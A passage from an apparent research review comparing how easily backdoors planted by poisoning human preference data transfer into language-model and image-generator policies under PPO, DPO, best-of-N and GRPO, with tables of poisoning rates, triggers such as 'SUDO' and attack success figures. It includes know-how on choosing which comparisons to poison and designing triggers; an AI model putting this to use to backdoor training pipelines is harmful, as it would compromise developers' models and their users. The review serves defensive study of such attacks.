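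We can still learn something about PPO from the results, because both methods can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. But best-of-N is more likely to reinforce rare behaviours. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of appearing in each response, it will appear in at least one of 32 responses more than a quarter of the time, and imitation then trains the policy directly on that response. So the thresholds for PPO could be quite different.

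Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target behaviour became more common from round to round and reached at least 10% of responses. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. After SFT, the target behaviour's frequency ranged from 0.3% to 31.1%. All 12 attacks that started above 5.3% succeeded, as did six of the other 12.

Near the bottom of that range, the starting rate predicts very little about the final rate. Positive mentions of refugees on Anthropic's data rose from 3.1% to 99.7%, while positive mentions of Coca-Cola on the Reddit data rose only from 3.2% to 6.1%. In both cases, the poisoned reward model usually scored the target behaviour above the response that annotators had originally preferred (95.4% of the time for refugees and 94.0% for Coca-Cola).

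A score of 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because a response has to beat 31 others to be chosen in best-of-32. If the comparisons were independent, which they aren't, a response with a 94% chance of winning each one would win all 31 only about 15% of the time. Another language model, PaLM 2, wrote the target responses used in the test, so the test doesn't show how the reward model scored the policy's own attempts.

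### Image generators

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, attacked text-to-image models. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO that samples several outputs for each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. If no output in a group shows the target behaviour, the model can't learn it from that group.

The triggers were ordinary words in the prompt, and the target was a visual feature not mentioned in the prompt. Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the comparisons, using subtly altered images that honest annotators would choose anyway. They tested two reward models, CLIP-RM and ImageReward, and trained two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether an image showed the target. The arrows run from the clean generator's result to the result of the generator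 trained with the poisoned reward model.

| Trigger and target | Poisoned reward model ranks target higher (CLIP-RM / ImageReward) | Target in SDXL's images | Target in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic accident, blood | 97.6% / 89.8% | 3.1% → 60.9% | 4.7% → 92.6% |
| Attractive lady, black skin | 96.8% / 98.4% | 2.3% → 52.4% | 1.6% → 67.6% |
| CEO, bald | 95.3% / 94.5% | 4.8% → 62.5% | 9.4% → 64.8% |
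| Fruit, strawberry | 100% / 98.4% | 9.4% → 85.9% | 6.3% → 89.8% |
| Cat, anime style | 91.4% / 88.3% | 3.9% → 53.1% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| Old, eyeglasses | 89.8% / 89.1% | 26.6% → 84.4% | 7.8% → 87.5% |

Eleven of the twelve attacks worked. The exception was the anime-cat attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which had drawn no anime cats in 256 images before the attack. Duan and colleagues suggest that the generator rarely or never sampled the style, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. SDXL, which already drew such cats 3.9% of the time, learned the behaviour.

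A lack of samples seems to explain the failure better than the reward models do. Anime cats had the smallest average score advantage of the six targets, but SDXL still learned the behaviour, and with ImageReward the advantage for eyeglasses was almost as small. This explanation rests on one failure, though, and zero in 256 means only that the true rate was probably below about 1.2%, not far from the 1.6% at which another attack on the same generator succeeded.

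### Does transfer follow how common the behaviour was?

The table below shows how often the target behaviour occurred before reinforcement learning, if the study measured it. Poisoning rates are shares of the comparisons unless otherwise noted.

| Attack | Policy training | Poisoning rate | Target behaviour beforehand | Effect in the reward model | Effect in the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
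| *BadGPT*, wrong sentiment after "cf" | PPO | 10% | Common, rate not given | 97.2% success | 98.4% success |
| Wang and colleagues, longer answers | PPO | 5% | Always available | Longer response wins 41.5% → 50.2% | 63 → 86 tokens |
| Same, after "How", RankPoison | PPO | 5% | Always available | 32.9% → 64.8% | 65 → 81 tokens |
| Same, after "How", random flips | PPO | 5% | Always available | 32.9% → 58.6% | 65 → 67 tokens |
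| Wang and colleagues, exclamation marks | PPO | 5% | 1.7% in the clean policy | Not given | 76.3% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | Best of 32, three rounds | 4.6%, plus 2.3% of SFT examples | 0.3–13.9% | Target wins 71–97% | 0.6–100% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | Best of 32, three rounds | 1%, plus 5.1% of SFT examples | 2.7–31.1% | Target wins 80–95% | 1.2–99.7% |
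| Duan and colleagues, SDXL | GRPO | 2% | 2.3–26.6% | Target wins 88–100% | 52–86% |
| Duan and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GRPO | 2% | 0.0–9.4% | Target wins 88–100% | 2.0–92.6% |

How common a target is at the start only loosely predicts how high it ends. In SDXL, the two targets that were most common at the start also ended highest, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5, baldness was the most common at the start and ended lowest of the five that worked. A behaviour seems to need to appear at least occasionally in the policy's samples, but beyond that, the strength of the reward and the details of training seem to matter more.

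Baumgärtner and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies poison, which is nearly the opposite of what Rando and Tramèr concluded. All of them could be right about their own experiments, because training that multiplies what the policy already does can raise a behavior's frequency from 3% to almost 100% but leave it at zero if the policy never does it. Rando and Tramèr don't report how often their policies complied with triggered requests before PPO, so it is unclear which case theirs resembles.

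## Is PPO harder to poison than DPO?

DPO trains a policy directly on the comparisons, with no reward model and no rollouts. If something in PPO protects the policy, the same poisoned comparisons should do more damage under DPO. A common claim is that an attacker has to poison about 4% of the comparisons to backdoor a policy trained with PPO, but only 0.5% for one trained with DPO.

The two numbers come from the abstract of a paper by Pathmanathan and colleagues, and they also appear in the version published at the AAAI conference as *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025). The eightfold gap mostly disappears when the attacker picks the comparisons in the same way for both methods, so it isn't good evidence that PPO itself is robust.

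### Where the two figures come from

Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the DPO figure but took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr, who put the threshold at around 5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues give it as "at least 4%" in their abstract and as 3–4% in their introduction.

The 0.5% applies only to an attacker who chooses the comparisons with the help of a trained model. This attacker first trains a policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{clean}}$, with DPO on the whole unpoisoned dataset, then gives every comparison the score

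$$s = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{clean}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{clean}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

and poisons the comparisons with the highest scores. These are the ones on which the clean policy separates the two responses most sharply. Once the attacker flips such a label, the slope of the DPO loss has size $\sigma(s)$ at the clean policy, which is close to 1 when $s$ is large, so the flipped comparison pulls on the policy about as hard as a single example can.

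An ordinary annotator could hardly do this, because it requires access to everyone else's comparisons and to the model the developer will train. A ranking made with one model also transfers poorly to another. Among the top 0.5% of comparisons for each model, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% in common, and Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either.

Their experiments otherwise follow Rando and Tramèr closely. They poisoned the same comparisons in the same way, then tested each policy on 200 prompts. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A clean reward model also scored the responses with and without the trigger, and the gap between the two scores measures how much worse the trigger makes the responses.

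The table gives both measures for Llama 2 7B, with the GPT-4 rating first and the reward gap second. "Selected" means the attacker used the score above.

| Epochs of DPO | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 4%, random | 4%, selected | 5%, random | 5%, selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.99 / −0.20 | 2.09 / 0.78 | 2.45 / 0.41 | 4.18 / 5.42 | 2.93 / 2.12 | 3.98 / 4.93 |
| 3 | 2.06 / 0.29 | 2.61 / 2.09 | 3.18 / 1.67 | 4.10 / 5.79 | 3.20 / 2.26 | 4.01 / 5.87 |
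| 4 | 2.13 / 0.08 | 2.96 / 2.18 | 3.48 / 3.09 | 4.23 / 6.33 | 2.93 / 3.61 | 4.18 / 6.13 |
| 5 | 2.26 / 0.08 | 3.42 / 2.46 | 3.43 / 3.02 | 4.24 / 5.55 | 2.93 / 4.26 | 4.32 / 5.80 |

With DPO, randomly chosen poison has almost no effect at 0.5%, even after five epochs. Selected poison works at that rate, but slowly. After two epochs the GPT-4 rating is only 0.1 higher than with random poison, and it takes five epochs to match 4% random poison. The headline therefore compares one epoch of PPO with random poison to up to five epochs of DPO with selected poison. Extra epochs matter for PPO too, since a second one lowered Rando and Tramèr's threshold to 3% or below.

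The 0.5% figure also depends on the model. On Gemma 7B, selected poison at that rate already gives a reward gap of 2.65 after two epochs, while on Mistral 7B the gap never exceeds 1.87.

### With random poison, the thresholds look alike

Pathmanathan and colleagues say in their discussion that DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO to randomly chosen poison, and that attacks on both required poisoning around 4–5% of the data. The abstract omits this finding.

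Even "4–5%" is a rough figure for DPO, because no poisoning rate between 1% and 4% was tested. With random poison and two epochs, Gemma 7B has a reward gap of −0.4 at 1% and 4.72 at 4%, so its threshold could easily be 2%. Mistral 7B has no obvious threshold. Its gap at 4% grows from 1.63 after two epochs to 3.01 after five.

The DPO and PPO results match more closely for Llama 2 7B, the model that Rando and Tramèr used. After two epochs of DPO, the reward gap is 0.41 at 4% random poison and 2.12 at 5%. Rando and Tramèr's PPO policies went from refusing to complying between the same two rates. Two epochs of DPO is arguably the right comparison, if one epoch of reward model training and one of PPO count as two epochs in total. The agreement could still be luck, since each number seems to come from a single trained policy.

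Pathmanathan and colleagues ran PPO once, in an appendix. They poisoned 10% of the comparisons at random and set β to 0.1 for both methods. They trained one policy with an epoch of PPO, after an epoch of reward model training, and the other with two epochs of DPO. The two policies came out similar. The comparison is fair, but 10% is twice the level at which Rando and Tramèr's attack worked, so this test wouldn't show a difference in thresholds between the methods. The same pair of runs at 2% or 3% would have been more informative.

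The remaining difference between PPO and DPO is the effect of selecting which comparisons to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make it robust to selected poison. They base this on Rando and Tramèr's oracle attack, which picked comparisons by almost the same criterion and barely helped against the reward model. They didn't train a PPO policy on selected poison themselves.

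Selection may help the attacker more with DPO because a comparison with a high score probably contains a blatantly harmful response, and DPO trains the policy on that text, whereas PPO doesn't. If that's right, PPO reduces what this attacker gains from selection, but the experiments haven't measured by how much.

### An experiment that ran both methods

*GREAT* trained policies with DPO and with PPO on the same poisoned data. Its own attack uses angry sentences as triggers. *GREAT* generated thousands of these with GPT-4.1, grouped them by similarity and took the most typical sentence from each group, so that the backdoor would respond to anger in general rather than to one fixed phrase. The baseline was Rando and Tramèr's trigger, "SUDO".

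The table shows the attack success rate on violent requests that contain a trigger from the training data. The poisoning rate is the share of harmless comparisons that were poisoned.

| Policy | Trigger | DPO, 1% | PPO, 1% | DPO, 10% | PPO, 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | SUDO | 67.5% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-2B | Angry sentences | 68.0% | 60.0% | 75.5% | 68.5% |
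| Llama-3.2-3B | SUDO | 66.0% | 62.3% | 80.0% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Angry sentences | 66.0% | 63.2% | 81.7% | 74.5% |

Poisoning 1% of the data appears to be more than enough to compromise PPO, which is hard to reconcile with a 5% threshold. The attack success rate is lower for PPO than for DPO in seven of the eight pairs, but only by 3 to 10 points. *GREAT* interprets this as agreement with Pathmanathan and colleagues that DPO is easier to poison.

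*GREAT*'s results conflict with Rando and Tramèr's partly because *GREAT* put triggers only on violent prompts and tested the policies only on violent prompts. A classifier found 8,578 of these prompts in the harmless half of the data. One per cent of all the comparisons is about 425, which is 5% of the violent ones. The poisoning rate in the data relevant to the test was therefore about the same as Rando and Tramèr's threshold. Rando and Tramèr had also found that less poison is enough when it all concerns one topic.

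The two studies also measured different things. In *GREAT*, GPT-4.1 labels each response as harmful or harmless, and a response that gives a warning but still answers counts as harmful. A human annotator agreed with 98.5% of 200 labels. Rando and Tramèr report only reward scores, so their 1% policy has no success rate to compare with the 62.5%.

### How much of the 62% is the trigger?

A success rate means little unless we also know how often the policy complies without the trigger. The closest measure in the paper is the rate of unintended harm on normal inputs, which is 22.7% for Gemma-2B and 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B for the PPO policies with 1% SUDO poison.

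Subtracting these from the success rates, which gives about 40 points, doesn't isolate the trigger's effect because the test for unintended harm uses a different mix of prompts. Of its 200 prompts, 50 are violent requests without a trigger, 100 are helpful requests without one, and 50 are helpful requests with one. A rate of 22.7% means about 45 harmful responses. If they all came from the violent requests, the policy would be complying with about 90% of those without any trigger, and "SUDO" would have no effect. If many came from the helpful requests, the trigger could have a large effect. The paper doesn't break the rate down by prompt type, and its PPO results include no policy trained without poison.

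The team also tested every policy on violent requests followed by angry sentences that were not in the training data, which gives a better baseline. An angry sentence isn't a trigger for a policy poisoned with "SUDO", so that policy's compliance on this test is roughly what one would see without a backdoor. The same test should trigger the backdoor in a policy poisoned with angry sentences. Subtracting the first policy's compliance from the second's gives an estimate of how much the backdoor adds.

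| Policy, poisoning rate | DPO: SUDO poison → angry poison | Difference | PPO: SUDO poison → angry poison | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B, 1% | 38.8% → 61.7% | 22.9 | 42.0% → 57.3% | 15.3 |
| Gemma-2B, 10% | 48.0% → 76.0% | 28.0 | 46.3% → 69.2% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1% | 39.9% → 68.8% | 28.9 | 43.7% → 65.5% | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | 45.8% → 81.2% | 35.4 | 49.4% → 75.4% | 26.0 |

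These policies comply with around 40% of violent requests even when the words after the request aren't their trigger. This very weak safety baseline accounts for most of the 62%. The backdoor adds only 15 to 22 points under PPO at a poisoning rate of 1%, but a policy that was immune below 5% wouldn't show this increase. The poison may also have raised the baseline somewhat, in which case the differences understate the attack's effect.

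By this measure, DPO picks up more of the backdoor than PPO in all four rows, by 5 to 9 points. Each success rate is based on 200 prompts, so chance alone could move it by about 7 points either way, and no single row would be convincing on its own. That DPO is higher in all four is some evidence of a real difference, although the rows share test prompts and models, so they aren't fully independent.

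Some of the 15 to 22 points in the PPO result may come from SFT rather than the reward model. The caption to the team's overview figure describes poisoned data for both SFT and DPO, and the team says its training follows Rando and Tramèr, who left the poison in the SFT data. If the team did the same, each policy was trained on every harmful response three times before PPO began, because SFT ran for three epochs.

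It is also unclear how strongly PPO optimized the policies against their reward models. The appendix states that each reward model started from the same pretrained model as its policy, but gives no learning rate, KL penalty or number of epochs for PPO. The team also tuned their training settings on runs with the SUDO attack and don't say what they were tuning for. If they chose the settings that made the attack most effective, a developer using other settings would see weaker backdoors with both PPO and DPO.

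### What the theory compares

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the question mathematically and reaches nearly the opposite ranking. In this analysis, DPO is the harder of the two to poison when the attacker wants behavior very different from what the model already does.

Their attacker has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ in mind and wants to add as few comparisons as possible to get the developer there:

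$$\min_{D} |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \big\lVert \pi^\dagger - L(\bar{D} \cup D,\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \big\rVert_1 \le \epsilon$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the set of honest comparisons, $D$ is the set the attacker adds, and $L$ is the training method, which turns comparisons and a starting model into a policy. The constraint requires the resulting policy to be within a distance $\epsilon$ of the target.

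To make the problem solvable, Nika and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of some fixed features of the prompt and response, $r(x,y) = \omega^\top \phi(x,y)$. They also assume that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in such features, with parameters $\theta$, up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The attacker knows the whole setup and can construct a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. The attacks in their proofs add many copies of essentially one comparison. Nika and colleagues leave label flipping, the attack used in the experiments, to future work.

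Both training methods in the analysis include a penalty with weight $\lambda$ that keeps the parameters small. For RLHF it is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2$, and for DPO it is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$. With $\bar{n}$ honest comparisons and single responses, as in a chatbot, the number of comparisons that the attacker has to add satisfies

$$\hat{n}_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \le \left\lceil \frac{\lambda \lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2\bar{n}\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{\xi} \right\rceil$$

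$$\hat{n}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \ge 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 \right\rceil - \bar{n}$$

where $\omega^\dagger$ is a reward vector that makes the target policy optimal, $\theta^\dagger$ contains the target policy's parameters, $\epsilon'$ is a tolerance on those parameters, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28. The first line is an upper bound: that many comparisons are always enough. The second is a lower bound: the attacker can't do it with fewer. As the target moves away from the starting model, the minimum for DPO grows with the square of the distance. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO then tends to stay closer to the starting model under attack than RLHF does.

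This result depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose that the reward model and the policy use the same features, and substitute $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The DPO loss then turns into the reward model's loss, term by term, and the policy that maximises the resulting reward (minus the KL penalty) is exactly the DPO policy. Only the penalties still differ:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2\beta^2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2$$

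With $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty with the same $\lambda$ is a hundred times as strong in DPO as in RLHF, which makes DPO look more robust. Without the penalty, the two methods give the same policy, with or without poisoning. The DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues proposed has no such penalty.

The bounds are also too loose to be informative when only a few per cent of the data is poisoned. If $\lambda$ is zero, the lower bound for DPO is negative. With a dataset the size of Anthropic's harmless half, $\lambda$ times the squared term in brackets has to exceed about 11,800 before the bound rises above zero. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in general terms. For a reward vector of length 1, the upper bound for RLHF is about seven poisoned comparisons for every honest one.

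Even tight bounds of this kind wouldn't establish how easily PPO can be poisoned. The analysis assumes that the RLHF learner finds the policy that maximises the objective without sampling rollouts or taking optimisation steps, so the attacker only has to poison the reward model. For an attack on a real PPO run to succeed, the run must also sample the target behaviour and reinforce it often enough. If it doesn't, the upper bound no longer holds, and the attacker may need far more poison than the formula gives or may fail with any amount.

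### Which comparisons are like for like?

The 4% figure for PPO and the 0.5% figure for DPO are not directly comparable, because the experiments also differed in how the attacker chose which comparisons to poison and in how long training lasted. A direct comparison would need a PPO policy trained for several epochs on data with 0.5% selected poison, and that result is missing.

Random poisoning of Llama 2 7B is a much fairer basis for comparing PPO and DPO, because Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same preference comparisons and the same kind of trigger as Rando and Tramèr. In this setting, the attack seems to start working on both methods at about the same poisoning rate, though there are no results between 1% and 4% to show this more precisely. The runs at 10% are consistent with this, but they probably would have been even if the attack started working at different rates.

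*GREAT* has the best-matched runs at a low poisoning rate. They suggest a modest advantage for PPO, whose backdoor is roughly a fifth to a third weaker than DPO's. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the PPO settings are undisclosed and the SFT data was probably poisoned. The SFT data may matter most. If it already teaches the policy to comply after the trigger, both methods start from a policy that has learned this behaviour, and PPO no longer has to discover it.

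## Is the reward model too small or its backdoor too weak?

Rando and Tramèr may have gotten their result because their reward models passed the backdoor on too weakly. Their 7B models may have been too small to learn the trigger as well as a larger model would. Alternatively, the reward model might have given the policy too little extra reward for complying, whatever the model's size. These two explanations need separate evidence because a reward model's size doesn't determine how strong its backdoor is.

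A weak backdoor is hard to rule out because backdoors are usually measured by accuracy on triggered pairs, which is a poor guide to how strongly a reward model influences the policy. But one of Rando and Tramèr's runs suggests that even their 3% backdoor was strong enough to work eventually. There is less evidence on reward model size, and it is inconclusive.

### A reversed ranking can still be a weak reward

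Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a harmful response that scores 0.01 points higher counts the same as one that scores five points higher. The size of that gap has a large effect on PPO, which trains on the scores themselves.

Take a triggered prompt on which every response either complies or refuses, and suppose that the poisoned reward model scores each compliant response $\Delta$ points above each refusal. Here $\Delta$ is the triggered reward gap. If the starting policy complies with probability $p_0$, then the policy that exactly maximises the PPO objective complies with probability $p^*$, where

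$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

This follows from Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The table gives $p^*$ for a few invented values.

| Triggered reward gap | β = 0.1, policy starts at 1% | β = 0.3, policy starts at 1% | β = 0.3, policy starts at 0.1% |
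| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 22% | 3% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 89% | 44% |

The ranking is completely reversed in every row, so accuracy on triggered pairs would be 0% throughout.

It is unclear which row applies to a real experiment. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of about one point corresponds to a 74% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring response. Rando and Tramèr's reward models ranked ordinary pairs correctly about that often. If a one-point gap is typical, Sanderson and colleagues' KL penalty of 0.3 would hold back a policy that rarely complies, however long PPO ran. But compliance and refusal probably differ more than the average pair in the dataset, so the real gap could be larger.

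A small gap also slows training. If we ignore the KL penalty, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's log-odds of complying is $p(1-p)\Delta$, so halving the gap halves the gradient. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a more general result about reward variance, which is how much the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt differ. In the example above, the reward variance is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. Policy gradient methods learn slowly when it is low, so a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly, while a much less accurate one can improve it fast. The theorem is about reward models without backdoors, but it also applies to backdoored ones if the attacker's preferences replace the true reward. It only proves that such reward models exist, so it doesn't show whether Rando and Tramèr trained one.

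Rando and Tramèr's plots of the score margins show that the trigger reverses the pairs the reward model was most confident about only at higher poisoning rates. At low rates, many of the reversed pairs probably had close scores, so reversing them changed the reward very little. That makes the 65% reversal at 0.5% poison less impressive than it looks. But Rando and Tramèr normalised both axes, so the plots don't show whether a typical gap was, for example, 0.2 points or 2.

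### The policy writes its own responses

Another weakness of accuracy is that the test pairs come from the dataset, while during PPO the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. Many of the refusals that Rando and Tramèr show are only two to five words long, and a compliant rollout would be in LLaMA-2's words rather than those of the Anthropic models that wrote the dataset. A gap measured on dataset pairs might be much smaller on these responses, or have the opposite sign.

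*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* found that reward models can do badly on inputs that differ only slightly from familiar ones. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as one asking for the primary colours in additive colour models and another asking for those in subtractive models. Given one of the questions, a reward model should score the correct answer above the answer to the other question. LLaMA 7B reward models trained on preference data from four datasets did so 53.6% of the time, averaged over the same datasets, against an estimated 82.8% for people.

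They cite Gao and colleagues (2022) for the underlying problem, that reward models overfit their training distribution and depart from human preferences outside it. None of this involved a trigger, and Rando and Tramèr's reward models clearly reacted to theirs. But a reward model that reliably prefers harmful responses in the dataset may be less reliable when scoring a policy's first clumsy attempt at complying.

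### Why does the attack work at 5% and not at 4%?

The trigger reversed 91% of the 7B reward model's rankings at 4% poison and 95% at 5%. The accuracies behind these figures differ by about 48 of 2,200 test pairs, barely more than chance could produce. A difference this small doesn't explain why one policy refused and the other complied.

The gap between the two scores might explain it. Once the ranking on a pair has flipped, accuracy on that pair stops changing, but the loss keeps pushing the scores apart. With $\beta = 0.3$ and a policy that starts at 1% compliance, raising the gap from 1.2 to 1.5 points would raise compliance from 35% to 60%. With greedy decoding, an increase like that could turn consistent refusal into consistent compliance. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a modest change in the reward could produce a sudden jump in compliance with little change in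 accuracy.

Their runs at lower poisoning rates allow a better test. For each 7B reward model, the table shows the share of rankings it reversed, calculated from its accuracies, and what happened to the policy.

| Poison | Rankings reversed | PPO epochs | Backdoor in the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3%, random | 74% | 1 | No |
| 3%, random | 74% | 2 | Yes, but weaker than at 5% |
| 3%, murder only | 92% | 1 | Yes on murder, little on other topics |
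| 3%, oracle | 95% | 1 | Outcome not stated |
| 4%, random | 91% | 1 | No |
| 5%, random | 95% | 1 | Yes |

The oracle run would be the most useful of these, but Rando and Tramèr don't state its outcome. They also don't make clear whether they trained that policy against the reward model in the table or against one with poison only in conversations about murder.

The murder-only attack is a partial substitute. Its reward model had almost the same accuracy on triggered pairs as the one with 4% random poison (30.2% against 30.4%), yet only the murder-only attack gave the policy a working backdoor, which worked mainly on murder prompts. Something that accuracy doesn't measure must have made the difference. The reward gap may have been larger on murder prompts, since all the poison was in that topic. The trigger also appeared in the policy's prompts on that topic far more often than it would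 have with randomly placed poison.

The two-epoch run is the best evidence that the backdoors weren't just too weak. Assuming Rando and Tramèr kept the same reward model and only ran PPO for longer, a reward model with just 74% of its rankings reversed steered the policy. Its reward gap must have been large enough to outweigh the KL penalty for complying, but it could still have been small enough to slow learning. If halving the gap roughly doubles the number of updates PPO needs, a weak backdoor and a short run look the same after one epoch.

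### Do larger reward models learn the backdoor better?

At 3% poison, the 13B reward model was much more affected than the 7B one, with an accuracy of 29.5% on triggered pairs against 38.2%. This gap isn't typical; if it were, a policy trained against a 13B reward model might have picked up the backdoor at 3%. A 13B model is more accurate to begin with, so a full reversal would leave it with an accuracy of about 24%. Allowing for this, the trigger reversed fewer of its rankings than of the 7B model's at 0.5% poison (60% against 65%), 4% (86% against 91%), 5% (89% against 95%) and 10% (93% against 97%).

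The result at 3% may therefore be luck. Rando and Tramèr see no clear sign that size matters and say that confirming this would require larger models. They never trained a policy against a 13B reward model, so the comparison does not extend to that size.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train many more models on poisoned comparisons, 22 in all, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so the results can't show whether a backdoor would transfer from a reward model to a policy. They are still relevant because a DPO policy has to learn the same reversed preferences that a reward model would.

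In the content injection attack, Fu and colleagues rewrote 3% of the preferred responses in Anthropic's data to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the trigger was present. In the alignment deterioration attack, they poisoned 5% of another dataset, UltraFeedback, by swapping the better and worse responses on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family. The content injection figures are the average rise in how often the model mentions the target, in percentage points, and the alignment deterioration figures are the average drop in a reward model's rating of the attacked quality.

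| Model family | Sizes | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B → 32B | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B → 14B | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1B → 7B | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B → 9B | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B → 9B | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7B → 13B | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that size has a mixed effect. That is right for content injection, where three model families became more vulnerable with size and three became less so. Results also differed greatly between targets, which the averages don't show. In Llama-2 7B, mentions of Tesla rose by 4 points and mentions of Trump by 96.

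Alignment deterioration is closer to Rando and Tramèr's attack, since it swaps existing responses, and the larger model deteriorated more in all six families. Across six sizes of Qwen-2.5, the damage grew with every increase in size. Most of the other increases are only three to five points, though, and larger models probably start with higher ratings, which leaves more room for a drop. This is modest evidence that larger models learn reversed preferences more readily.

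The same experiments suggest another reason why an attack might seem to start working suddenly. When Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate up to 5%, the logarithm of how often a model mentioned the target rose roughly linearly. For Llama-3 8B and Tesla, each extra percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about four. An evaluator who notices only large effects would see nothing at low poisoning rates and then a jump. This trend can't continue for long, since for Trump it would already put the frequency above 100% at 3% poison.

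### The 1.7B model that resisted

Sanderson and colleagues did use PPO at several sizes, with Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and Llama-3 8B. Their attack worked only when they poisoned the SFT data as well as the comparisons. With 2% of the refusal examples and 5% of the comparisons poisoned, the backdoor survived PPO in the three larger policies but not in the 1.7B one, which still resisted when they poisoned 10% of the comparisons. They call this a capacity threshold. (The caption of their chart of the successful PPO attack names the 1.7B model, which contradicts their text and another of their figures, so the caption is probably wrong.)

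It is unclear whether the policy's capacity or the reward model's capacity matters. The clean reward models that Sanderson and colleagues used for scoring started from the same base model as the policy. If the poisoned reward models did too, they grew with the policy from 1.7B to 8B, but the paper doesn't give their sizes.

There is some reason to suspect the reward model. Under DPO, the same 1.7B policy learned the backdoor completely from 2% poisoned comparisons, even with clean SFT data, so the policy evidently has the capacity to comply when the trigger is present and refuse when it is absent. The 1.7B reward model may not have learned the reversed ranking well enough. Sanderson and colleagues don't report how their poisoned reward models scored triggered pairs, which would have been a simple way to check.

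The policy could also be responsible, because the successful attacks relied on a backdoor from SFT surviving PPO. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the attack success rate after SFT, DPO and GRPO grew with the size of the model. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at preserving a rare association between a trigger and a behaviour. The poison was in the pretraining data, so a larger reward model can't explain this result.

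Training settings are another possible cause. Sanderson and colleagues list one learning rate and one KL penalty for PPO at all model sizes, and settings that suit an 8B policy may have trained the 1.7B policy too little or too aggressively.

Small reward models can pass a backdoor to a policy, whatever protected the 1.7B policy. Those in *GREAT* had only 2 and 3 billion parameters, although poisoned SFT data may have helped the attack. The one in *BadGPT* was far smaller, but its task was much easier. None of these experiments varied the reward model's size while keeping the policy the same, so we can't tell from them whether a larger reward model makes the attack easier.

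## Does training show the policy the trigger too rarely?

PPO can reward a triggered response only if some of its training prompts contain the trigger. In the runs where Rando and Tramèr's attack failed, at most one prompt in 25 contained it, which may have been too few for the policy to learn the backdoor.

The trigger's rarity probably weakened the attack, but mostly because nearly all the other prompts taught the policy the opposite behaviour. In a different kind of reinforcement learning, where the other prompts were maths problems, an attack worked with triggers in about 2% of the prompts. We can't tell from Rando and Tramèr's own runs how much rarity matters, because each increase in poison also changed the reward model.

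### Where the triggered prompts come from

Rando and Tramèr assume that PPO reuses the prompts from the poisoned comparisons, an assumption they call crucial. Sanderson and colleagues also ran PPO on the dataset they had poisoned for the reward model.

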